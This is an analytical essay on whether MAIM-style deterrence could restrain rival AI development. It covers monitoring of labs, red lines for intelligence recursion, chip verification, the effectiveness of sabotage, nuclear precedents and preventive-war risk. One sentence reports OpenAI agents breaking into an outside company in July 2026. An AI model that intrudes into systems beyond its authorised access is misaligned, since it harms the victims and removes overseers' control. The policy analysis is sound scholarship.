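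Satellites cannot show what the chips are computing or how good the methods are. An improved algorithm may be only a few pages of code. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity points out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, which a count of chips would miss. OpenAI has proposed that companies instead publish perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. But the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure.

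How much of a company's research AI is doing is even harder for outsiders to see, although "Superintelligence Strategy" makes this the main thing to watch. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March. OpenAI measured this from its internal records, and it wants a law requiring every lab to track and publish such indicators.

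### What evaluators with access can measure

Even a spy inside a laboratory might not be able to recognize a dangerous project in time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a METR report on public models, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR usually measures the length of task a model can complete half the time. To do this, testers need tasks hard enough for the model to fail, and they need to know how long skilled people would take to complete them. Such tasks become scarce and expensive as models improve. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR could only place one model's limit somewhere between 5 and 66 hours.

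METR's November update added longer tasks and some that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers cannot mark such work, yet AI may need this kind of judgement, such as knowing which line of research to pursue, to do research without people.

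METR had far better access during its 11 weeks at Anthropic than a rival would have. Much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

Anthropic had its own red line to check. The company has promised extra security and monitoring once its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, as 80,000 Hours explains. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR later estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line, but the range is compatible with both views.

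A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be able to tell whether a company has crossed the limit the company set for itself if the company and the evaluators it invited in cannot. The service may not need to know that, because learning that a rival's research had sped up at all could be enough to alarm the service's own government. But it would need a source inside the company to learn even this, since much of Anthropic's acceleration came from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

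### Where to draw a red line

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to deter an intelligence recursion above all, which makes it MAIM's main red line. David Abecassis of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined this choice in April 2025. He drew up seven conditions for successful deterrence from the existing literature, some of it by Mazarr:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
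2. The state making the threat can detect a crossing.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It is believably able to carry out the threat.
5. It is believably willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets several of these conditions, but he thinks its main defect is the lack of a usable red line. A recursion is about the last moment at which anyone could react. If it ran its course in days or weeks, a rival might not notice it in time, let alone decide what to do. Very little also separates acceptable work from forbidden work, since the agents that write ordinary software can write the code for the next AI.

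He also expects what strategists call salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. AI does a little more of the research each month, and no single month's increase seems worth a war. Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this well, since its own staff could not have named the day research became too automated.

A government could instead draw the line earlier, at models capable of starting a recursion. Abecassis sees problems with this as well. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research, so the rule would cover much ordinary software development. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it much more capable after the main training has finished. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

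"Superintelligence Strategy" says that states could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because the threat works only if a state can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival lets inspectors in, but he knows of no precedent for that, and states tend to resist blackmail.

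He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters, both of which outsiders can see. This rule would delay most advanced AI, including its benefits. It has also become harder to apply since he wrote, because the companies have kept building datacenters. A government that objected to a new datacenter in 2025 would have been trying to deter its construction. Once the datacenter is operating, the government would have to compel its owner to give something up, which Schelling thought was much harder than deterrence.

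### Watching the wrong things

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would misread each other even with a suitable red line. They would concentrate on chips, compute and datacenters, but a breakthrough might come from a better algorithm, a new model design or more efficient use of data. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model cost far less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, and it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

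DeepSeek had already released a preview of R1 and a detailed technical report on the model it was built on in the last weeks of 2024, so the surprise is better evidence that officials were not paying attention than that they could not have known. The surprise still supports Arnold's point about what to watch, because counting DeepSeek's chips would have given little warning.

Arnold also worries that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies and analysts to follow, and that development is spread over many companies, including at least a dozen in the United States, each with several sites. A third worry is that spying can itself cause a crisis, because an agent who measures a laboratory's progress can also steal its methods, and the victim can't know which the agent came to do. A government that fears sabotage would also have reason to spread false information to seem further behind than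 it is.

For now, the number of companies probably matters least, because a recursion would need an enormous amount of compute and few companies have that much. Espionage is harder to dismiss, because spying on an AI project could help a rival build its own, whereas a photograph of a silo did not help anyone build a better missile. The Soviet Union and the United States tolerated a lot of that kind of spying.

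### How well the reply holds up

Hendrycks and Khoja answered both critics in September 2025. On speed, they argued that a recursion lasting months to years would leave rivals plenty of time. The gradual acceleration at Anthropic gives this some support, although people were still directing the research there. But a rival would need part of that time to find out what was happening. METR needed 11 weeks with the company's help, which would be more than 40 per cent of a six-month recursion, before a government had decided on anything. A slow recursion would also suit salami slicing.

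Their second answer is that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring nuclear retaliation. They have not specified how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, laws that require people to be "reasonable" work without defining the word.

The cyberattack example is of limited help because a government that shuts down a power grid knows it has done so and is uncertain only about the response. If a country's companies automate a little more research each month, its government may not know that it has done anything. Laws can use vague words because courts decide the doubtful cases, but there is no such court for the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague, and want continuing talks to clarify the rest. If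 talks fail, they say, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had crossed a line.

Their third answer is the most persuasive. If a recursion is too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the inspections that MAIM recommends could support earlier lines with more room for error. Abecassis wants something similar. His circularity objection still applies to work inside laboratories, but much less to datacenters, which satellites can find without anyone's consent. A government could begin with a line it can already monitor, such as a limit on the size of new sites, and offer to relax it for owners who let inspectors in.

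### False alarms and missed warnings

Arnold distinguishes between false alarms and missed warnings. In a false alarm, the United States might see China collecting chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, which could lead to needless sabotage and then escalation. In a missed warning, it might overlook a new kind of model until China had an unbeatable lead. Missing such a warning could leave a country permanently at its rival's mercy.

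Suppose a rival has 100 large AI projects, only one of them dangerous. An intelligence service correctly flags a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. On average, it will raise more than five false alarms for every correct one, so an alarm has only about a 15 per cent chance of being correct.

Whether to act on it depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed warning costs *M*, and sabotage is sure to work, the government does better to act when the chance of real danger is above

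*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a real warning is ten times as bad as sabotaging the wrong project, the threshold for acting is a 9 per cent chance that the alarm is real, and the government will act on an alarm that is probably false. If sabotaging the wrong project could start a nuclear war, the two mistakes may be about equally bad. The threshold then rises to 50 per cent, and the government should wait. Cheap, deniable sabotage lowers *F*, the harm from acting on a false alarm, so governments that have this option will probably sabotage the wrong project more often.

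Better information reduces both kinds of error. Inspections that cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise the chance that an alarm was correct from 15 per cent to about 65 per cent.

Nuclear false alarms ended quickly. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, and when no missiles arrived he knew he was right. Nothing comparable would end a false alarm about AI, because an intelligence service that searches for a secret project and finds nothing may conclude either that the project doesn't exist or that the rival has hidden it well.

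### What verification could do in 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements on AI and divided the work into three tasks: preventing cheating at sites already under inspection, bringing new chips under inspection, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically possible, mainly because inspectors could in the worst case cut a site's power or halt chip production. They don't address whether governments would agree to that. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI needs less compute. If methods keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, after two years a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do what once took 80,000.

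| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where large datacenters are | In use | Misses small sites and cannot reveal their purpose |
| Timing of signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Feasible with existing technology | Covers only chips that take part |
| Visits by inspectors | Which chips are at a site | Possible now | Intrusive, and needs many staff |
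| Checks on how chips are used | Whether declared chips did only permitted work | In development | Misses undeclared chips |
| Continuous monitoring designed to defeat deliberate deception | Whether an owner is cheating | Not yet feasible | Technical and organisational obstacles |
| Inspection by AI | Whether a developer's code keeps its commitments | A proposal | Both sides must trust the AI |

The timing method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. *Near-Term Verification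 Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers the method less invasive than visits and suggests using export controls to test tools that a treaty might later need. It adds that such tools detect violations but cannot enforce the rules by themselves.

Inspectors could start visiting datacenters now if governments let them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no technical obstacle to this, but visits take a lot of labour and leave datacenters unmonitored in between. Checks on how chips are used could cover those periods. An inspector might rerun part of a declared training run to confirm the stated result, or, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes, review the training data for forbidden improvements. These checks only work on chips the owner has declared. They would still be worth having, since most of the world's compute is in large clusters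 that a cheat would want to use.

AI inspectors are the least developed of these ideas, though they would be the most useful for detecting a recursion. An inspector would have to judge how much people were still directing the research, and METR's tests suggest that current models are weakest at judgement. Each government would also have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector, which is difficult because nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights.

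The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, is among the sceptics who think the whole approach is mistaken. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI rivals compete over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, skilled people and energy (NIPP, 2026). This is a good objection to treating models like missiles. It applies less to chips, which inspectors can count, provided that the treaty does not treat the number of chips as a measure of capability.

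### When inspection is also espionage

Daley mainly worries that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines a treaty that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. To check the size, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its compute in a crisis and which sites do military work. AI increases the risk of exposure because it can combine harmless-looking records with satellite images and job advertisements to work out what a laboratory is planning.

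A country that fears this will hand over less data, so its rival will be less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty can then use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which revives the original fear. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that the Soviet Union might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but very hard to do unnoticed, and the science alone was not enough to decide how seriously to take the risk.

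Daley's remedies include monitoring systems that release only the answer to the agreed question and let the inspected country check what information leaves the building. Researchers have measured how much information leaks in six small verification tasks of this kind, but nobody has shown that the approach would withstand a hostile state. Daley also wants the answer quickly, because detecting a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model would be too late to serve as a warning.

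This assumes that both governments value warning of a rival's project more than the chance to surprise the rival. Daley thinks that is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last, but a government confident of lasting dominance would have little reason to let others monitor it. He recommends that governments that do want warning test the monitoring tools together before negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of scientists began doing this for the nuclear test ban in 1976, and the work took two decades.

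## Would threats of sabotage deter, and would states carry them out?

Under MAIM, a government that finds a dangerous AI project in a rival country threatens to sabotage it, and the rival holds back. This requires that sabotage would work and that the rival believes the threat. A government might be able to wreck a datacenter but be too afraid of the response to try. Fear of a rival's AI might also lead straight to war without deterring anyone.

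Researchers at RAND raised most of these doubts within days of the publication of "Superintelligence Strategy". Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that AI development offers an attacker too many dispersed targets and that constant threats would put both powers on hair-trigger alert. They also thought being attacked would leave a government little worse off than stopping its own project. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney built on that commentary and added doubts about identifying the attacker, how quickly a project would recover, and how the victim would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to both critiques in September 2025.

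### How much time sabotage would buy

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a destroyed datacenter, move its training runs elsewhere or put its chips underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects still depend on enormous, exposed sites, and that protecting them would take time and money away from the race.

How long an attack delays a project depends largely on how quickly new chips arrive. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys nine-tenths of it. The country is left with as much compute as it had more than three years earlier. But its suppliers keep delivering, and the next year's deliveries equal the entire stock it had before the attack. After one year the country is about ten months behind its old schedule, after two years about four months, and after three years about two. It can shorten the delay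 by moving surviving chips from chatbots to its leading laboratory. Its developers also still have copies of their models and everything they have learned.

An attacker would do better to stop deliveries of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chain for the best AI hardware is fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. Without new chips, the country in the example would stay at a tenth of its former compute. But the most important factories are in Taiwan, and they make chips that both Chinese and American companies use. If China attacked or blockaded them, it would hurt its own AI industry and probably start the war over Taiwan that both governments have so far avoided.

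A ten-month delay can still matter a great deal in a close race. If American developers are nine months ahead, the delay would let their Chinese competitors catch up, provided the United States did not sabotage Chinese datacenters in return. The United States probably would, and then both countries would lose time without either gaining on the other. Someone who mainly wants AI to advance more slowly might welcome that result, but a government that attacked in order to catch up would not.

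### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the usual precedent for MAIM. Their effects are hard to measure because nobody knows how fast the programmes would have advanced without the attacks.

| Attack | Damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Loss of the reactor | Disputed, and possibly negative |
| Israel on Syria's al-Kibar reactor, September 2007 | Loss of the reactor | Apparently permanent |
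| Stuxnet, a computer worm, on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, 2009–10 | About 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges | Estimates range from very little to two years |
| Israel and the United States on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Severe damage to the main enrichment sites | Early estimates ranged from a few months to two years |

Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the main warning that sabotage can backfire. France had supplied the reactor, international inspectors visited it, and it was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. After the attack, Iraq began a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors missed before the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Dan Reiter reported in 2005 that Iraq's nuclear programme had grown from about 400 scientists to 7,000 over the years following the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi records and interviewed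 Iraqi scientists, concluded that the attack had turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. An attack on a datacenter might likewise persuade a government to take over a commercial AI project and hide it.

Syria's experience was the opposite. Its programme depended on one reactor, which it had built with North Korean help and did not want to admit to. Israel stayed officially silent about the attack for more than ten years, so the Syrian government could deny that anything important had happened and did not have to retaliate. Such silence is part of the appeal of covert sabotage, but it would be harder to maintain after an attack on a large American datacenter, whose customers would notice within minutes that it had stopped working.

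Even the people responsible for Stuxnet may not have known how well it had worked. American officials reportedly believed that the wider cyber campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a year and a half to two years. Several outside analysts thought the delay was much shorter, since Iran replaced the broken machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. The worm also spread to computers in other countries, where security companies found it in 2010 and analyzed it. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility, and Iran did not go to war over the attack.

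Hendrycks and Khoja cite Iran as the precedent for MAIM. Israel began bombing in June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Iran restricted inspectors' access after the attacks, so they lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time hitting its armed forces and senior leaders.

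Iran's nuclear program offers evidence both for and against the view that threats of attack deter. Iran enriched uranium almost to weapons grade despite two decades of such threats. But American intelligence agencies believed in early 2025 that it had not decided to build a bomb, and fear of attack may have been one reason. A government that wanted the benefits of advanced AI could similarly automate nearly all of its research and stop just short of whatever its rivals had said they would not tolerate.

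None of the three countries in the table had nuclear weapons when they were attacked, and all were much weaker than the United States. The table is therefore better evidence of how long sabotage delays a project than of whether anyone would dare to sabotage a great power's project.

### The datacenters that Iran hit

In March 2026 Iran carried out the first military attacks on commercial datacenters. According to the Modern War Institute article *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026), Iranian missiles and drones struck three Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the February attack. Banks, payment companies and other customers lost services. About a month later another attack damaged an Oracle datacenter in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google, legitimate military targets.

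The attacks confirm one premise of MAIM, that datacenters are large, fixed and easy to hit. They also show that a state may treat a private company's computers as a military target. Vogt and Kollars add that an attacker does not have to hit the building, because a datacenter also depends on local power, water and communications.

But Vogt and Kollars think Iran wanted to punish American companies and the local organisations that used their services, and to show that more attacks would follow if its demands were not met. It was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, whereas MAIM relies mainly on such denial. The disruption to banks also doesn't indicate how long an AI project would take to recover. A bank can often move its records and software to a datacenter in another country within days or weeks. A developer that loses a site with 100,000 of the newest chips may find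 no equivalent to rent, and have to wait until someone builds one.

The political circumstances also differed greatly from those of a superpower crisis. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it had less reason to fear starting one, and the datacenters were in small countries without nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute article predicts that most American and Chinese datacenters will stay in their home countries, which would protect them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks".

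The Gulf attacks are therefore a better guide to the risks for datacenters abroad. Cheap energy has drawn American companies to the Gulf, and investors are still funding very large sites in Saudi Arabia and Oman. Chinese companies have trained models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The United States would not need to bomb those chips, since it could try to get the datacenters' owners to cut off their Chinese customers.

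### Whether the target would give up

MAIM may fail to deter even if sabotage works. Rehman and colleagues write that a government that halts its AI development loses its programme, just as it would in an attack, so it may decide that it might as well continue. David Abecassis of MIRI also doubts that losing the programme would deter a determined rival.

Whether they are right depends on how large the prize is and how reliable the sabotage. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100, the project costs 10, and giving up is worth nothing. If sabotage would stop the project with probability *s*, carrying on is worth

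100(1 − *s*) − 10

on average. The government gains by carrying on unless sabotage is more than 90 per cent certain to succeed. If the prize were worth 1,000, sabotage would have to be more than 99 per cent certain. MAIM assumes that the prize is enormous, so this is an awkward result for it.

One remedy is to threaten something besides the project. If the government also expected to lose 50 in other ways whenever sabotage succeeded, it would give up the project once sabotage was more than 60 per cent likely to succeed. The highest rung of the MAIM ladder, which threatens assets unrelated to AI, could add such a loss, but it is also the rung closest to general war.

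The other remedy is to make stopping more attractive. An offer worth 30 to a government that stops would also lower the required certainty to 60 per cent, without any extra threat. Delaney thinks China might make such an offer by limiting its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. He argues that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably be willing to do this, whereas sabotaging them while racing ahead itself would invite escalation. For the offer to be believable, the two countries would need some way to verify each other's restraint.

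Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If the threats concerned particular methods, especially an intelligence recursion, the rival might also choose safer ones.

However, a government may do better by protecting its project than by abandoning it. Suppose that sabotage in the example has a 95 per cent chance of success. Carrying on then loses the government 5 on average, so it should give up. But if it can cut that chance to 60 per cent by spending another 20 on hardening its datacenters, carrying on gains it 10 on average. The threat then leads the government to harden the project rather than cancel it. MAIM's rule against fortifying datacenters is meant to prevent this, but a government determined to continue has little reason to follow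 the rule.

Hendrycks and Khoja say its rivals could then justifiably consider "sober next steps". By that stage deterrence has failed, and the rivals have to choose between a larger attack and accepting the project, the choice MAIM was supposed to spare them.

### Whether the attacker would dare

The country that owns the project can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If Chinese leaders feared that sabotaging an American datacenter might lead to nuclear war, they might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence. The review reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", and a cyberattack on one company's datacenter would hardly qualify, though missile attacks on dozens of datacenters might.

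Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague American threats have protected the power grid, but this argument also counts against them. If such threats can protect a grid, they may also protect a large datacenter, which supplies businesses and armed forces and depends on that grid. The example therefore helps the country that owns the AI project at least as much as a country that wants to sabotage it.

The most believable threats are also the least likely to stop a project. States hack one another constantly, so a threat to hack an AI company is credible, but the company's engineers might repair the damage in weeks. Missiles would do more lasting harm. But Wildeford and Delaney note that people regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at datacenters as unthinkable, and MAIM would require them to see the training as the act of war.

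Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once security officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The RAND researchers call threatened sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance. They also note that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little encouragement to prepare attacks on a rival's technology, since that is already their job.

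This last point is probably right about preparation. But political leaders decide whether to attack, and they have to consider the consequences. They would have to change their minds without a demonstration like Hiroshima. Leaders in both countries would have to do so, because an attack that one government considers self-defence can still look like aggression to the other.

A gradual approach might make the threat more believable. Delaney suggests that China could start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. Without these early attacks, Washington might take a Chinese warning for a bluff, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. This approach resembles Schelling's method of raising the shared risk step by step, and it has the same drawback, which is that the danger has to be real.

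American politics could also make it difficult for a president to give in. Wildeford and Delaney think that a president who slowed AI development under a Chinese threat might be accused of yielding to blackmail, even if slowing down was in the national interest. They also think public opposition to war could make a president more willing to slow down. Delaney adds that a president could avoid the accusation by presenting the slowdown as an American decision about safety. That would be easier after covert sabotage than after an open attack.

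A mistake about who carried out an attack could start a war, even if fear of sabotage deters a government that could never identify the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's methods or act with no clear operator. If the OpenAI agents that broke into an outside company in July 2026 had damaged a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for the first step of an American sabotage campaign.

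### Preventive wars that did not happen

The TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which has the same authors as "Superintelligence Strategy", says that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin "would not stand idly by if a U.S. monopoly on power was imminent". It compares this with the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly, which eventually gave way to mutual assured destruction. But the American nuclear monopoly ended because the Soviet Union built its own bomb. It stole American designs but did not try to destroy American laboratories or factories.

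Several prominent people in the United States and Britain wanted to attack the Soviet Union or threaten it with war to stop its nuclear programme. In January 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. His policy is close to a one-sided version of MAIM. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, also favoured an early attack.

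Calls for war continued after the first Soviet test. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases if ordered to.

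The US government considered preventive war against the Soviet Union and rejected it. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet troops could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The Eisenhower administration formally ruled out preventive war in 1954. A government with superintelligence might think NSC 68's two military reasons no longer applied, but public repugnance would still be a reason not to attack.

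China came closer to being attacked. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials went on to study air strikes, sabotage and the use of Taiwanese agents.

A State Department study in April 1964 argued against an attack, on the grounds that bombing would at best put the Chinese plants out of operation for perhaps four or five years and that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. On 15 September President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, though they remained willing to explore joint action with Moscow. The Soviet ambassador was no more interested than Khrushchev had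 been. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

American analysts had also been wrong about the first Chinese bomb. They had expected it to use plutonium, but fallout from the test showed that it had used uranium. An attack on the plant that worried planners most might therefore have missed the one that made the bomb's uranium.

In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. China already had a small nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union did not attack, and historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders considered it.

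In these cases the stronger country feared a rival's new weapon, had the means to attack and decided not to. American officials decided against attacking China when it had no nuclear weapons, whereas attacking American or Chinese AI today would mean attacking a nuclear power. These precedents are evidence against the prediction that great powers will readily sabotage one another. They are weaker evidence if leaders believe that a rival's AI threatens their country's survival, because American officials in 1964 had concluded that they could tolerate a Chinese bomb.

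### How likely an attack is

In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI would make preventive war more likely. They develop a framework of variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack and apply it to three scenarios. They examine the political consequences of continued progress towards AGI, leaving aside whether it is technically possible.

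In theories of preventive war, the decision to attack generally depends on how large and sudden the expected shift in power is, how sure leaders are that it is coming, and what they expect the rival to do with its new strength. It also depends on whether an attack would prevent the shift and how heavy the attacker's losses would be. A government is likely to attack only if most of these factors favour it. If leaders had to be convinced on five independent points, with a 60 per cent chance on each, they would be convinced on all five only about 8 per cent of the time. But the points are connected, since leaders who believe in a sudden shift are more likely to accept heavy losses to stop it, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

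Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the second finding.

MAIM is mostly about the second kind of attack, in which a country that is behind sabotages the leader. There are good reasons to expect the first kind, in which the leader attacks, to be more tempting. A state that already has AGI knows what the system can do and may be able to use it in the attack, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast, against a stronger opponent. The United States was in the leader's position between 1945 and 1949, and Groves's memorandum shows how the temptation can arise. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader's reassurances matter more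 than MAIM implies, because the leader may be the one that attacks.

RAND has also watched people make such decisions in exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario Two Moonshots, in which players advised the American president. Intelligence agencies first told them that the Chinese Communist Party had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for support.

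The players often recommended helping American companies through capital investment and looser energy rules. They also looked for ways to give them access to sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether a claim of AGI was true and whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

The players' willingness to take risks depended mainly on what they believed about AI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, faster than the government's normal procedures would allow, and more seriously considered measures that could damage stability between the United States and China. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those more concerned with safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

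The players in Two Moonshots faced an announcement rather than an attack, and their recommendations were much less warlike than those in RAND's Cyber Surprise games, where many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese AI. The difference fits the theory of preventive war fairly well. The Americans in Cyber Surprise were already losing access to Chinese networks, so waiting would clearly hurt them, whereas those in Two Moonshots had up to a year to strengthen their own position. Such exercises suggest that a government would first look for ways to catch up, though they do not measure the likelihood of war.

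### What Stokes wrote about bombing datacenters

In early September 2026, the idea of attacking Chinese datacenters received wide publicity. At the end of August, CNAS had published "Superpowers and AGI" by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also advises the government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, but neither recommendation calls for bombing anything.

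The report discusses bombing as an option. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes writes that a country that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missile and bomb attacks the final option, which would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk", and adds that bombing would cross a major threshold.

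Press accounts made this sound more like a proposal than it was. In TechRadar's headline, Stokes tells the United States to bomb the datacenters. An AI-written entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, describes the strikes as a recommendation. Both exaggerate. Still, an exercise about when to intervene does treat intervention as a real possibility, and Stokes includes military force among the means.

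Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for force. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost, and might fail. If he is right, the United States would usually have time to respond in ways less dangerous than force after China had built AGI.

In Beijing, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* condemned talk of attacking civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It also warned that the idea might pass from a think tank into official policy, because people often move between think tanks and government. It argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers or chip factories a strategic threat.

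A state newspaper would probably condemn such a proposal whatever its government planned, so the article is weak evidence of how China would respond to an actual attack. It is better evidence about the change in attitudes that Hendrycks and Khoja are counting on, because it shows that Beijing still publicly describes an attack on a datacenter as aggression rather than self-defence. TechRadar asked whether China would be equally justified in bombing American datacenters to protect itself. Under MAIM, it would be if the United States were making a bid for superintelligence. An American government that wanted the threat to restrain China would have to accept that it applied to American companies too.
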